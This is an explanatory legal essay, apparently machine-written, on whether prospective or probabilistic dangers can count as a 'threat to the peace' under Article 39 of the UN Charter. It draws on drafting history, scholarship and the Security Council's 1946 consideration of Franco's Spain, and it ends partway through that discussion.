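# Can a Future or Uncertain Danger Be a "Threat to the Peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter?

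## What must the Security Council find before it can impose binding measures?

The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, gives the Security Council the power to order sanctions and authorise military force against a state. Before the Council can use that power, Article 39 requires it to make a finding, called a determination, that a "threat to the peace" exists, or that a state has broken the peace or committed aggression. Unlike a breach or an act of aggression, which has already happened when the Council votes, a threat concerns harm still to come. Governments have argued since 1946 about how far ahead the Council may look, mostly over nuclear weapons that a state did not yet have. In September 2026 the Council also discussed advanced AI as a safety risk in its own right, and some of the feared systems do not exist yet either.

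The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, describes the omission as deliberate, meant to let the Council respond to crises that nobody could foresee. Al-Jbori also thinks it has become a source of strain, because in practice the five states with a veto decide what counts as a threat.

### Votes, resolutions and statements

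The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council had eleven members at the time of the early cases, and an amendment in the 1960s increased the number (Wood and Sthoeger, 2022, *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*).

Under Article 27, the Council decides procedural matters by nine votes. All other decisions, including a determination, need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. Read literally, this wording requires all five permanent members to vote yes. In practice, a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations explains in *Vote and Majority Required*, and the text passes if nine others support it. The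 Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 with four of the five permanent members abstaining, according to the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council. A proposed determination therefore fails if one permanent member votes against it or if any seven members withhold their support.

Article 27 also requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. This requirement does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, which covers enforcement and opens with Article 39. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions in a dispute to which it is a party.

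The Council speaks mainly through resolutions, which members vote on, and presidential statements, which need consensus before the Council's president reads them out in a public meeting (United Nations, *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*). The need for consensus makes a statement harder to obtain in one respect, since a single elected member can hold it up. *In Hindsight* (2012), by the research organisation Security Council Report, reports an average of 46 statements a year from 1994, but only 22 in 2011.

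Sources disagree on whether a presidential statement can be legally binding. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching guide, *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)*, gives the common view that it cannot. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, reject that view. They point out that the Charter never uses the word "resolution", only "decisions", and conclude that a text's legal effect depends on its content. They cite a 2015 statement in which the Council demanded that the armed group Boko Haram disarm. But they concede that members put most mandatory provisions into resolutions, because governments believe that resolutions carry more weight. A statement that calls some danger a threat is good evidence of what fifteen governments would agree to say, but a lawyer looking for a binding order will usually have to find it in a resolution.

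### The articles in order

Nine provisions do most of the work. The quoted words come from the Charter text that the United Nations publishes.

| Article | Operative words | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1(1) | "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" | Part of the UN's first purpose |
| 24 | "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" | Members give the Council this task, and it acts on their behalf within the UN's purposes and principles |
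| 25 | "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council" | Members' duty to obey |
| 33 | "likely to endanger" | Parties to a dispute this serious must first try to settle it peacefully, and the Council may call on them to do so |
| 34 | "may investigate" | The Council may find out whether a dispute or situation has reached that level |
| 39 | "shall determine the existence of any threat to the peace" | The finding that opens enforcement |
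| 40 | "provisional measures" | Steps the Council may call for to stop a situation getting worse |
| 41 | "measures not involving the use of armed force" | Sanctions and similar measures |
| 42 | "action by air, sea, or land forces" | Military force |

Once the Security Council has made a determination under Article 39, it can choose between making recommendations and taking measures under Articles 41 and 42, so finding a threat does not oblige it to take enforcement action. Under Article 40, it typically asks for a ceasefire or a withdrawal of troops. Article 41 covers trade embargoes, travel bans and frozen funds, but the Council has applied it more broadly. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* lists the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda under that article.

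The Council can authorise force before sanctions have failed. Article 42 applies if the Council considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it can rely on a prediction that they would be inadequate. The Council has no troops of its own because governments never concluded the agreements that were supposed to supply them, so it authorises peacekeepers, coalitions or regional organisations instead.

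A Security Council resolution can bind states even if it was not adopted under Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, reached this conclusion in its advisory opinion on Namibia (*Namibia*, 1971). South Africa had governed the territory under an international mandate and stayed after the General Assembly ended the mandate. In resolution 276 (1970), the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called on all states to avoid dealings that implied otherwise. South Africa's defenders objected that Article 25 covered only enforcement measures. The Court disagreed because Article 25 applies to the Council's "decisions" without that limit and is not part of Chapter VII. Articles 48 and 49 also already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered nothing else. To tell whether a resolution binds, the judges looked at its wording,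 the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council had invoked and the surrounding circumstances. A decision that passes this test binds every UN member, including those that voted against it, and takes priority over their other treaties under Article 103.

Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, builds on the opinion to argue that the Council can use its general responsibility under Article 24 to issue binding orders about dangers that fall short of a threat to the peace, as long as the orders are not coercive. The Council would still need a determination under Article 39 before it could impose sanctions or authorize force.

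### Two levels of danger

The lower level is a dispute or situation "likely to endanger" international peace and security. Chapter VI applies at this level, and the Council can urge the parties to negotiate, recommend a procedure or propose terms. Under Article 34, the Council can investigate a situation that merely "might lead to international friction".

The Security Council can discuss a dispute without anyone first proving a threat to the peace. In June 2021, Ethiopia was about to fill the reservoir behind its new dam on the Blue Nile for the second time, without an agreement with the countries downstream. Sudan and Egypt wrote to the Council. Egypt's foreign minister argued that the dam was causing international friction which, if it continued, "could endanger" peace. Ethiopia replied that the dam threatened nobody. The Council met on 8 July, as the United Nations recounts in *Consideration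 of the provisions of Chapter VI of the Charter*. Under Article 99, the UN Secretary-General can also raise "any matter" that in his opinion may threaten peace.

The upper level is a "threat to the peace". Pobjie argues that because the Council's powers grow at this level, it is reasonable to read the phrase as requiring harm that is both more likely and greater than at the lower level. In a 1955 study that Pobjie quotes, Leland Goodrich and Anne Simons attribute the difference to "the immediacy and seriousness of the danger".

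Other lawyers doubt that there is much measurable difference between the two levels. Nigel White found that the two labels often describe the same kind of facts, and that the choice between them mainly reflects the political climate in the Council. Hans Kelsen, writing in 1950, left the choice entirely to the Council's discretion. In the *Tadić* case (1995), the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal called the threat to the peace more of a political concept than a legal one, but held that the Council must at least stay within the UN's purposes and principles. The drafting history supports the doubts. According to White, an early proposal would have tied the finding of a threat to the failure of peaceful settlement, and the drafters dropped it because it would have restricted the Council. Likelihood and seriousness explain why the Charter has two levels, but they do not amount to a test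 that a state could hold the Council to.

The label the Council chooses can still affect whether its measures bind. On 1 July 2020 it unanimously adopted resolution 2532, which found the COVID-19 pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security and demanded a ceasefire in every conflict on the Council's agenda. The quoted phrase comes from Article 33, and *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, published in ESIL Reflections, treats the demand as a recommendation under Chapter VI. Pobjie thinks the demand might bind under Article 24 but calls the point unclear. The Council could have removed most of the doubt by determining that there was a threat to the peace and expressly ordering the ceasefire under Chapter VII.

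A third phrase, "threat to international peace and security", is harder to classify because the Council uses it at both levels. It appears in the resolutions on Somalia (1992) and Rwanda (1994), which imposed Chapter VII measures, and in the 2014 resolution on Ebola, which Pobjie places outside Chapter VII. Pobjie would treat the phrase as legally distinct from a "threat to the peace". The Somalia and Rwanda resolutions make that distinction hard to maintain on wording alone, so it is safer to look at which powers the Council said it was using.

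### Future dangers and uncertain ones

The Council has mostly acted on harm that was already visible. Win, in *Re-reading Article 39 of the UN Charter in the Language of Peace*, criticizes the Council for repairing peace after it has broken down, although Article 24 charges it with maintaining peace. Win cites the refugees who fled repression in Iraq in 1991, the fighting in Yugoslavia the same year and the humanitarian crisis in Rwanda in 1994. But resolution 161 (1961) on the Congo, which Win also cites, fits this pattern badly, because the Council was worried about "the danger of widespread civil war", a war that had not yet spread.

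A threat also does not have to come from a particular state or dispute. The United Nations' own summary of practice includes "potential or generic threats", such as terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Wood and Sthoeger defend this use of Article 39. They accept that a breach of the peace or an act of aggression will usually be a specific event, but find nothing in the text that limits threats in the same way. Resolution 1540 (2004), on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, is based on a general danger of this kind. Wood and Sthoeger also warn that governments may stop complying if the Council routinely legislates in this way.

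Such cases mix two ideas that should be kept separate. A threat is prospective when its source, such as a weapon or a machine, does not yet exist or is not yet in use. For example, a government may have sworn to invade an island and just started building the landing ships. The purpose of the ships is clear, but they do not exist yet. A threat is probabilistic when one can only say how likely it is to cause harm. For example, a country may keep old nuclear missiles on alert behind an unreliable warning system. The missiles already exist, but they may never be launched.

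A danger can be both future and uncertain. If a state enriches uranium without having decided whether to build a bomb, the source of the threat does not yet exist and the harm is uncertain. In a 2006 presidential statement, the Council declared that a North Korean nuclear test "would represent a clear threat to international peace and security". The test had not yet happened, and the wording suggests that the threat also lay in the future. Whether such a threat can "exist" in the sense of Article 39 is a separate question of interpretation.

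The two kinds of doubt call for different evidence. An inspector can count hulls in a shipyard, but no inspection can establish the chance that a warning system will fail on a given night. Waiting may not help either, because the missiles could go decades without an accident and still have been dangerous the whole time.

Four questions bring out where a particular danger stands:

1. What exists already?
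2. Which steps are still missing?
3. How likely is the harm?
4. How soon could it come?

The state enriching uranium may already have a stock of material and the machines that made it. The missing steps might include enriching the material further and building a working warhead and a missile to carry it. How likely the state is to complete these steps depends largely on a political decision that outsiders cannot observe and that the government may not have made. Completing them could take months or years, depending on how many can be done at the same time. Timing is also central to the law of self-defence under Article 51, where states argue over whether they may strike before an attack has begun.

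A state's capability and intentions may suggest different levels of danger. It may have nearly everything it needs to build a weapon but no wish to do so, or firmly intend to build one but have little more than a laboratory. On Pobjie's reading, the size of the possible harm also matters, but governments seldom disagree about that in the case of nuclear weapons.

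## Can a danger that lies in the future be a threat that exists now?

Article 39 requires the Security Council to determine the "existence" of a threat. Lawyers who want to keep the Council's powers narrow rely on that word to argue that the Council has nothing to find when nobody has built the weapon or decided on the attack. Lawyers who favor broader powers reply that a threat always concerns something that has not happened yet. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the first argument is about when the threat must exist and the reply is about when the harm must occur.

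De la Serna Galván (2011), in *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)*, interprets "threat to the peace" using the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which also apply as customary law to older treaties such as the Charter. An interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have since applied the treaty. The drafting records come last, and can be used to confirm the result or to help if the words remain obscure or lead to an absurd outcome.

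### What "existence" requires

The dictionaries that de la Serna Galván consults define a threat as a statement of an intention to do harm, or as "an indication of an approaching menace". Either way, the harm is still to come. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten each other with force, and Roscini (2007) likewise points out in *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law* that once the harm has occurred, it is a use of force and no longer a threat. If the Council could find a threat to the peace only after fighting began, the phrase would add very little to "breach of the peace", which appears beside it in Article 39.

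But each dictionary definition also requires something in the present, either a statement or a sign. A government that may one day turn hostile has not threatened anybody. So the word "existence" excludes a danger for which the only evidence is a belief that a threat will arise later.

A threat can do damage before anyone carries it out. In 1995 and 1996, around the time of two Taiwanese elections, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and rehearsed a landing. Roscini recounts that Taiwan's stock market and currency fell abruptly, people hoarded food and withdrew their savings, and some fish prices rose by 60%. China did not invade, but it would be odd to say that there had been no threat.

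Supporters of the narrow reading also argue from the Charter's structure. Article 34 lets the Council investigate to "determine" whether a dispute or situation is "likely to endanger" peace, while Article 39 requires it to determine the "existence" of a threat. The drafters evidently knew how to write a test of likelihood, and they put it in Chapter VI. If likelihood were also enough for Article 39, the argument goes, the Council could move straight to sanctions whenever Chapter VI applied, and the lower test would serve no purpose. The United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 also distinguishes the two tests.

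This argument works against anyone who would accept any likelihood of harm, however small, but not against someone who requires a high one. A law may let officials inspect a factory that could be unsafe and close a factory that is dangerous. Both powers concern accidents that have not happened, but the power to inspect is still useful because it covers factories that are not dangerous enough to close.

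A better version of the argument is that a situation only "likely to endanger" peace may not be dangerous yet, because to endanger peace is to create a danger to it. A threat under Article 39 is a danger that already exists, even though no harm has occurred yet. The Council seemed to draw this line over Cyprus. In December 1963, Turkey threatened to invade the island unless the rights of Turkish Cypriots were safe, and it sent warships and aircraft to the northern coast. In March 1964, the Council described the situation as "likely to threaten international peace and security". It did not find an actual threat until Turkey invaded in 1974.

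The distinction between a danger that may arise and one that has arisen explains the text, but the Council has not applied it consistently. In the case of Cyprus, it chose the weaker wording even though warships off the coast and an express threat of invasion seem to have been a danger that had already arisen. In 1986, as Roscini notes, it treated South Africa's threats against neighbouring states as a threat to the peace. South Africa's record may explain part of the difference, since the Council had objected to its aggressive policies in the region nine years earlier.

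The last argument for the narrow reading is that a determination allows the Council to use grave powers. During the 1963 debates on apartheid, the American delegate told the Council that the UN's founders had reserved coercion for actual international violence or "such a clear and present threat to peace" that no reasonable alternative remained. *Petulant and Contrary* (Paige 2017), a study of how the five permanent members have used the phrase "threat to the peace", quotes the speech as typical of the American approach.

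The delegate was describing when coercion is justified, which is a slightly different question from when a threat exists. Even after determining that a threat exists, the Council can limit itself to a recommendation, so it can take its doubts into account when choosing a response. This will only partly reassure the targeted state, because the determination has removed the main legal barrier to sanctions and force. The gravity of these powers is a good reason to require strong evidence, but a weaker reason to require that the harm be near, because there can be strong evidence of an attack planned for three years from now.

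### What "prevention" adds

Supporters of a wide reading point out that Article 39 covers "any" threat. That word does widen the kinds of danger the Council may consider. De la Serna Galván cites a 1992 presidential statement in which the Council went beyond military dangers to economic, social, humanitarian and ecological ones. But non-military dangers, such as famine, can also be present ones, so including them does not relieve the Council of having to find that the threat exists.

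Article 39 is more helpful where it says that the Council takes measures to "maintain or restore international peace and security", because maintaining peace means acting while it still holds. Article 50, which lets states consult the Council if its measures against another country cause them economic problems, refers to "preventive or enforcement measures". The United Nations' summary of the article places both kinds under Chapter VII. So the Council can act before fighting starts, but neither phrase settles how long before.

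The best textual support for a wide reading of Article 39 is Article 1(1), which calls on the UN to act collectively for the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace". Preventing a threat means acting before it exists. The phrase already appears in DFAT's *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1944), the Australian foreign ministry's edition of the draft from which the Charter grew. Peaceful settlement, the subject of Chapter VI, has its own clause later in the same sentence of Article 1(1), so it is hard to argue that prevention belongs only to that chapter.

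Defenders of the narrow reading have two answers. First, Article 1 sets out purposes, and the Council must find its powers elsewhere in the Charter. Second, if preventing a threat differs from removing one, there must be a time before the threat exists, and Article 39 applies only once the threat exists. Before then, the Council could investigate, recommend a settlement or, if Pobjie is right about Article 24, issue binding non-coercive orders.

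These answers seem right as far as they go, but Article 1(1) is still relevant because the Vienna rules make a treaty's purpose part of its interpretation. When the facts leave it unclear whether a threat exists yet, the Charter's preventive aim gives the Council some reason to settle the doubt early, but no reason to skip the question.

### Why the drafters did not define the terms

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China prepared the first draft of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. Fifty governments then negotiated the Charter in San Francisco between April and June 1945. The 1944 draft already required the Council to decide on the "existence of any threat to the peace", and it covered breaches and aggression in the same way. The words "existence" and "any", which lawyers now use to support opposite readings, therefore both come from the same sentence of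 that draft.

Several governments wanted something more definite. A conference paper of May 1945, which Ferencz reprints in *Defining International Aggression*, sets out their amendments. Bolivia proposed seven acts that would make a state an aggressor, from invasion to ignoring the judgment of an international court, and wanted collective measures to follow immediately. The Philippines proposed a list that covered threats as well. A nation would count as "threatening the peace or as an aggressor" if it was the first to do any of the following:

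- declare war on another nation;
- invade or attack its territory, ships or aircraft;
- blockade it;
- interfere in its internal affairs by arming or funding factions there, or by setting up agencies to spread subversive propaganda.

Every item on the Philippine list is something a state has already done. The list was not presented as complete, but it would have given the Council little help in dealing with a state that was quietly building up its forces. It would also have blurred the line between threat and aggression, since most of its examples of threats to the peace were acts of war.

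The committee that dealt with enforcement declined to define aggression. On 8 June 1945, it reviewed the report of its rapporteur, the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour. The minutes appear in the United Nations Information Organizations' *Documents of the United Nations Conference on International Organization* (1945). The reason given in the report was that progress in modern warfare "renders very difficult the definition of all cases of aggression". (The French version, which the committee used as its working text, has the milder "assez difficile", or "rather difficult".) At Bolivia's suggestion, the rapporteur changed the heading from "Definition of Aggression" to "Determination of Acts of Aggression". The new heading fit the outcome, since the committee had left the matter to a decision-maker instead of adopting a definition. The committee approved the passage unanimously.

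That explanation concerned aggression. On threats, de la Serna Galván relies on an account by the lawyer Valeria Santori, who says that some states proposed limits on the Council's discretion, but the committee chose to let the Council alone decide what constitutes a threat to the peace. Paige likewise reports that every attempt to define the phrase failed. The same worry about changing technology plausibly applied to threats, perhaps with more force, but the minutes of 8 June do not record anyone making that point.

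The delegates may only have wanted the Council to be free to deal with new weapons once they appeared, so their worry does not show that they expected it to act before such weapons existed. The first atomic test was still five weeks away when the committee met.

When the General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression by consensus in 1974, it again did not address threats. According to the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, the text borrows heavily from Article 2(4) but omits that article's reference to threats. Even for aggression, the Council may decide from the circumstances not to make a finding, for example because the acts were not grave enough.

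The drafting history thus favours giving the Security Council wide discretion over what counts as a threat. On timing, it slightly favours the narrow reading, because the word "existence" stayed in the text from the first draft to the last while governments argued over almost everything around it.

### How much discretion the word leaves

Hans Kelsen held in 1950 that the Council alone decides what counts as a threat. On that view, a threat exists for legal purposes when the Council says it does, and whether the danger lies in the future is largely irrelevant. Benedetto Conforti, in a standard textbook on UN law, also treats "threat to the peace" as a vague and elastic concept that need not involve military operations of any kind.

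Other scholars see more limits on the Council. Nico Krisch, writing on Article 39 in the 2012 edition of the commentary edited by Bruno Simma and others, says the Council has broad discretion within the law. Erika de Wet, in a 2004 book on the Council's Chapter VII powers, ties "threat to the peace" to situations with the potential to provoke armed conflict between states. A situation can have that potential today even if the conflict never comes, so this view leaves room for future harm while still giving "existence" a meaning. Santori, whom de la Serna Galván quotes, sets a much stricter test, requiring "a real, concrete and specific emergency" that the Council must address quickly.

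Kelsen's view is hard to refute as a description of what happens, because the Council rarely has to answer to anyone for its findings. It is less convincing as a reading of the Charter, because a body with the final say on whether a threat exists can still be wrong, just as a referee can be wrong about whether a ball crossed the line.

The UN's summary of practice refers to "potential or generic threats", which seems at first to count against the narrow reading. The summary is part of the Repertoire, the official record of how the Council has applied the Charter, and the phrase appears under the heading of Article 39, straight after the passage on wars and internal conflicts.

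However, "potential" and "generic" mean different things. A generic threat has no particular culprit, as in resolution 1540 and in resolution 1373 (2001) on terrorism, while a potential threat may not have arisen. The Repertoire's examples are terrorist acts, the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and the trade in small arms, all of which were going on when the Council acted. They are good evidence that a threat can be generic, but much weaker evidence that it can be merely potential. The phrase also comes from UN staff, and no government has voted on it.

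### Present facts, future harm

The text of Article 39 best fits a position between the two sides, that the threat must exist now but the harm need not. The Council would have to identify facts it can establish today and explain how they create the risk. A Council sub-committee drew a similar distinction in 1946, when it called Franco's Spain a potential menace but not an existing threat. According to UN reports from 2004 and 2005, the Council may act before a threat becomes imminent, which is compatible with this position as long as a threat already exists.

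The requirement risks becoming too easy to meet, because almost every future danger has some present cause, such as uranium in the ground or a university physics department. To keep "existence" from becoming a formality, the Council would have to show that present facts make the harm substantially more likely, and say what else would have to happen before the harm could occur. The more the danger depends on decisions that nobody has yet taken, the harder it is to say that a threat already exists.

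A research programme is the hardest case. Its staff, budget and equipment exist even if the weapon does not, but the same laboratory can serve a weapon, a power station or no particular purpose. Roscini discusses this problem under Article 2(4), where acquiring arms may be preparation for an attack, a means of intimidation or lawful, depending on the state's intent. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal in Germany said that without aggressive intent, "there is no evil inherent in a nation making itself militarily strong".

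Intent matters less under Article 39, because a threat to the peace need not involve a threat of force or any breach of law. A programme could alarm a neighbour into attacking, whatever its purpose. A programme on its own is still weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger evidence if the state hides it, if it makes little sense for civilian use, or if the state is only a few steps from a working weapon.

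A stated plan to do harm at least makes the intention public, and it is a threat in the dictionary sense. Roscini argues that such a threat needs no demands attached. If a "delirious dictator" promises to annihilate a state, that is a threat even if the victim can do nothing to avoid the harm. Roscini also thinks the harm need not be due soon, though other lawyers disagree. Hints such as "we have not ruled out anything" can be enough if officials repeat them often.

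A state may plan an attack without the means to carry it out. San Marino told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that "the threat does not work unless it is credible". It was discussing the threat of force, but credibility matters at least as much when the Security Council has to decide whether there is a risk. The case for finding a threat is weaker if the landing ships for an invasion are only planned than if half of them have been built.

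Under Article 2(4), a secret plan to attack is not a threat, because it cannot intimidate a victim who never learns of it. It would be strange to apply this rule to Article 39, because a surprise attack endangers peace more than an announced one. Secrecy only makes it harder for the Council to find evidence of the plan.

Suppose developers in several countries are racing to build the same dangerous machine, and each cuts back on testing for fear that another will finish first. The race and the skipped tests are already present facts. Nobody intends any harm, so this is not a threat in the sense of Article 2(4), which requires the outcome to depend on the will of the party making the threat. Article 39 has no such condition, and the Council has already found threats without naming a culprit.

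A race could therefore count as a threat, but the Council would need evidence that it was making an accident or a conflict more likely, because companies and governments often compete without endangering peace. The Council would also have to show that the machine could do enough damage to affect international peace. If the machine is unfinished, that claim would rest on a prediction. Even strong evidence of a race would not establish it if nobody understands what effects the machine would have.

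### What the permanent members say

Paige studied the meaning of "threat to the peace" by analysing what the five permanent members said in 22 sets of debates, from Spain in 1946 to Syria's chemical weapons in 2013, and comparing the reasons each gave for supporting or opposing a finding. Most earlier studies had looked at resolutions, which record what the members could agree on. Paige likens this to reading a court's orders and ignoring the judgment, and it misses the cases where the Council decided to do nothing.

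| Member | What it tends to look for, according to Paige |
|---|---|
| United States | Gravity first, usually the scale of violence under way; then democracy, human rights and breaches of law |
| United Kingdom | Gravity first, then formal legal reasoning from the facts |
| France | The merits of each case; the member most willing to support a finding |
| Russia | A workable solution, respect for self-determination and a clear basis in the Council's mandate |
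| China | Non-interference, gravity and a peaceful outcome; the narrowest view of the five |

China opposed a finding in 11 of the 22 cases, but it often abstained when the other four permanent members were in favour. If the United States tends to judge gravity by the violence already under way, it would be harder to get the Council to act on a purely future danger.

The members have been more flexible about weapons. Paige found all five willing to treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace. In the 2004 debates on keeping such weapons from terrorists, the United States spoke of a "clear and present threat", and Britain said that the Council "should not have to wait for such a tragedy in order to act". Russia said more tentatively that the problem "is becoming one of the crucial threats" to peace. Britain's remark is close to the middle position, since it implies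 that the threat already exists although the tragedy has not happened. Russia's wording could mean that the threat was still taking shape, but Russia voted for the resolution.

Paige concludes that each permanent member has a working definition of a threat to the peace, but "definition" seems too strong. The table shows priorities, and a lawyer could not use them to determine whether an unfinished weapon qualifies. Paige also describes France as so unpredictable that there is "no telling" what it will care about on a given day, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has a settled definition. The members' public reasons may also differ from their real ones, though other governments can still hold them to the public ones.

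Paige's thesis is inconsistent about the Council as a whole. In the abstract, Paige claims that a shared definition exists in the middle ground between the five permanent members, but in the conclusion, Paige finds no pattern in the decisions of the Council as a single body. The abstract of Paige's 2019 book of the same title includes only the claim about individual members, which is safer.

On the requirement of present facts, Paige found that Council members preferred facts from a UN source, usually the Secretary-General, to facts from a government with an interest in the outcome. They were much less interested in advice. Across the 22 cases, the Council followed only one recommendation from its fact-finders, which was to do nothing. A government that wants the Council to act on a neighbour's research programme would therefore do better with an inspector's report than with its own intelligence,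 but should not expect the inspector's recommendations to carry much weight.

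## What did the Council decide in 1946 about a possible atomic programme in Spain?

The Council never ruled on atomic research in Spain. In April 1946, Poland asked it to act against General Francisco Franco's government, alleging, among other things, that German scientists were doing atomic research in Spain. Britain replied that there was no evidence of this. A sub-committee examined the whole complaint and concluded that Franco's Spain was a "potential menace" to peace but not an "existing threat". This conclusion is the clearest early statement of the narrow reading of Article 39, although the Council did not adopt it as a rule.

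### Poland's complaint

Franco had won the Spanish civil war in 1939 with German and Italian help and stayed in power after his allies lost the Second World War. On 17 April 1946, the Polish delegate, Oskar Lange, asked the Council to declare that the regime's existence and activities had "endangered international peace and security". Lange's draft also called on all UN members to break off diplomatic relations with Spain and cited Articles 39 and 41 as the Council's authority.

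Many members doubted that the facts supported this. On 29 April, the Council adopted resolution 4 without a dissenting vote. It recalled the members' moral condemnation of the regime and appointed a sub-committee of Australia, Brazil, China, France and Poland to study the case. The sub-committee was to help the Council determine whether the situation in Spain had caused international friction and whether it "does endanger" peace, and if so, what practical measures the UN could take. The resolution did not use the phrase "threat to the peace", but the sub-committee could hardly avoid Article 39, because Poland had asked for a sanction listed in Article 41.

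### What evidence did the sub-committee have?

Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, chaired the sub-committee and described its work to the Council on 6 June. According to the UN Security Council's *Quarante-quatrième séance* (1946), the bilingual record of that meeting, the sub-committee asked governments for information under nine headings, then put further questions to particular governments and asked UN staff for special studies. Seven governments sent memoranda, among them the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and so did the Spanish Republican government, Franco's rival. The sub-committee finished its report (S/75) on 31 May, the day it was due, and added a memorandum of factual findings (S/76).

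It therefore depended largely on what governments chose to send. This was a weak way to test a claim about secret research, since a government could truthfully report that it had no evidence of a laboratory without ever having looked for one. But the lack of evidence counted against Poland's claim because Poland was asking for action.

If the allegation was true, some scientists were at work but there was no weapon, so the threat was still prospective and at a very early stage. Britain disputed the facts in its reply and left open whether such research, if proved, could be a threat to the peace. The Council did not take up that question afterwards, and no speaker mentioned the allegation at the meetings of 6, 13 and 18 June. Atomic energy came up only when the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission was due to hold its first meeting on 14 June,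 when the Council also wanted to meet.

There was much more evidence about the Spanish army, but most of it concerned the war that had just ended. Gromyko summarised the Soviet material on 13 June, as the UN Security Council's *Quarante-cinquième séance* (1946) records:

- 47,000 Spanish officers and men, the equivalent of three divisions, had fought against the Red Army, alongside a Spanish air squadron.
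- Spanish decrees gave these troops the rights of the regular army, which made it hard to pass them off as volunteers.
- Germany and Spain had signed a secret protocol in February 1943.
- In May 1941, a German attaché had reported that a Spanish general had orders to prepare for an entry into Portugal.

This was good evidence that Franco had been willing to join a powerful ally in aggression, but not of what Spain could do alone in 1946. Gromyko answered that people had once called Mussolini incapable of starting a war in Europe, and that Mussolini had joined Hitler's. The comparison works only if Spain had a stronger aggressor to join, and Gromyko did not name one.

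Evatt relied more on the regime's effects abroad. Several governments had broken off relations with Spain and recognised the rival government, and France had closed its border. Spain had also recently hindered Allied efforts to remove what remained of Nazism. These facts showed friction between states, which is part of the test in Article 34, but they did not show that Spain was preparing to attack anyone.

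### An "existing threat" and a "potential menace"

The sub-committee concluded that the regime's activities were not "an existing threat to the peace" under Article 39, but had created a situation that was "a potential menace to international peace and security". The situation met the lower test of Article 34 because it was "likely to endanger" peace if it continued. All five members accepted the findings of fact and the recommendations, but Poland entered a reservation about the interpretation of Article 39.

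The sub-committee proposed only recommendations because it placed the case under Chapter VI. It wanted the Council to endorse a declaration of 4 March in which the United States, Britain and France said they hoped Spaniards would bring about Franco's peaceful withdrawal. The Council would then send the case to the General Assembly. Unless Franco left and political freedom returned, the Assembly was to recommend that every UN member break off diplomatic relations with Franco's government. The sub-committee later added, at the suggestion of the United States, that the Assembly could take other action instead.

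The Egyptian delegate, Afifi Pasha, thought the sub-committee was contradicting itself by proposing to break off relations, one of the sanctions in Article 41, after finding that Article 39 did not apply. Gromyko made much the same objection. Evatt had already given the best answer on 6 June, when he said that each state was free to decide whether to keep an embassy in Madrid. The Assembly could therefore recommend the step without any finding of a threat, but on the sub-committee's view the Council could not order it without one.

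The finding also made it harder to answer the objection that Spain's government was a domestic matter. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Having found no threat, the sub-committee could not use the exception. Evatt argued instead that the closed border and the broken relations had made the matter international. Britain still had legal doubts and reserved the right to raise them in the Assembly.

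### "Any threat to the peace is potential by nature"

On 18 June, Lange explained Poland's reservation in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Forty-seventh meeting* (1946). He saw no sense in distinguishing a potential threat from an actual one. "Any threat to the peace is potential by nature," he said. It might mature the next day or in five years, and once it was no longer potential, it was aggression. He argued that if Article 39 excluded potential threats, the Council could not have acted against Italy before it invaded Ethiopia, or against Germany before it bombed Polish cities.

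Lange also argued from the list of sanctions in Article 41, which includes cutting postal links and breaking off diplomatic relations. He reasoned that such measures would be pointless against a state about to attack, when only military force could help. He inferred that the drafters must have had more distant threats in mind as well.

Gromyko had reached the same conclusion five days earlier. He argued that, on the sub-committee's reading, Spain would become a real threat only when it took military action, and by then it would already be committing aggression. Mexico went beyond arguing that potential threats count and held that the regime was already a threat to the peace. It still agreed to support the sub-committee's recommendations, though its delegate considered them less effective than the measure Mexico had favoured.

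These arguments are convincing against anyone who would make the Council wait until troops are about to cross a border, but less so against the sub-committee, which had said that the threat must exist, not that an attack must be near. Lange's examples show the difference. Before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, it had rearmed and occupied much of Czechoslovakia, so the Council could have pointed to many present facts, far more than it had against Spain in 1946. Lange also proposed no test of how likely or serious a threat had to be, so his reading would leave little role for the lower test in Article 34.

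### Was it a dispute about law or about evidence?

The French delegate, Alexandre Parodi, who was then president of the Council, had tried to reconcile the two sides on 6 June. He agreed with Poland that a threat always concerns something that has not happened yet. In his view, the sub-committee had chosen Article 34 on the facts, after judging how serious and imminent this threat was, and had not meant that Article 39 applies only when a threat is about to be carried out. On that reading, the Council could not have acted against Hitler until the last moment, when, as Parodi said, it is too late.

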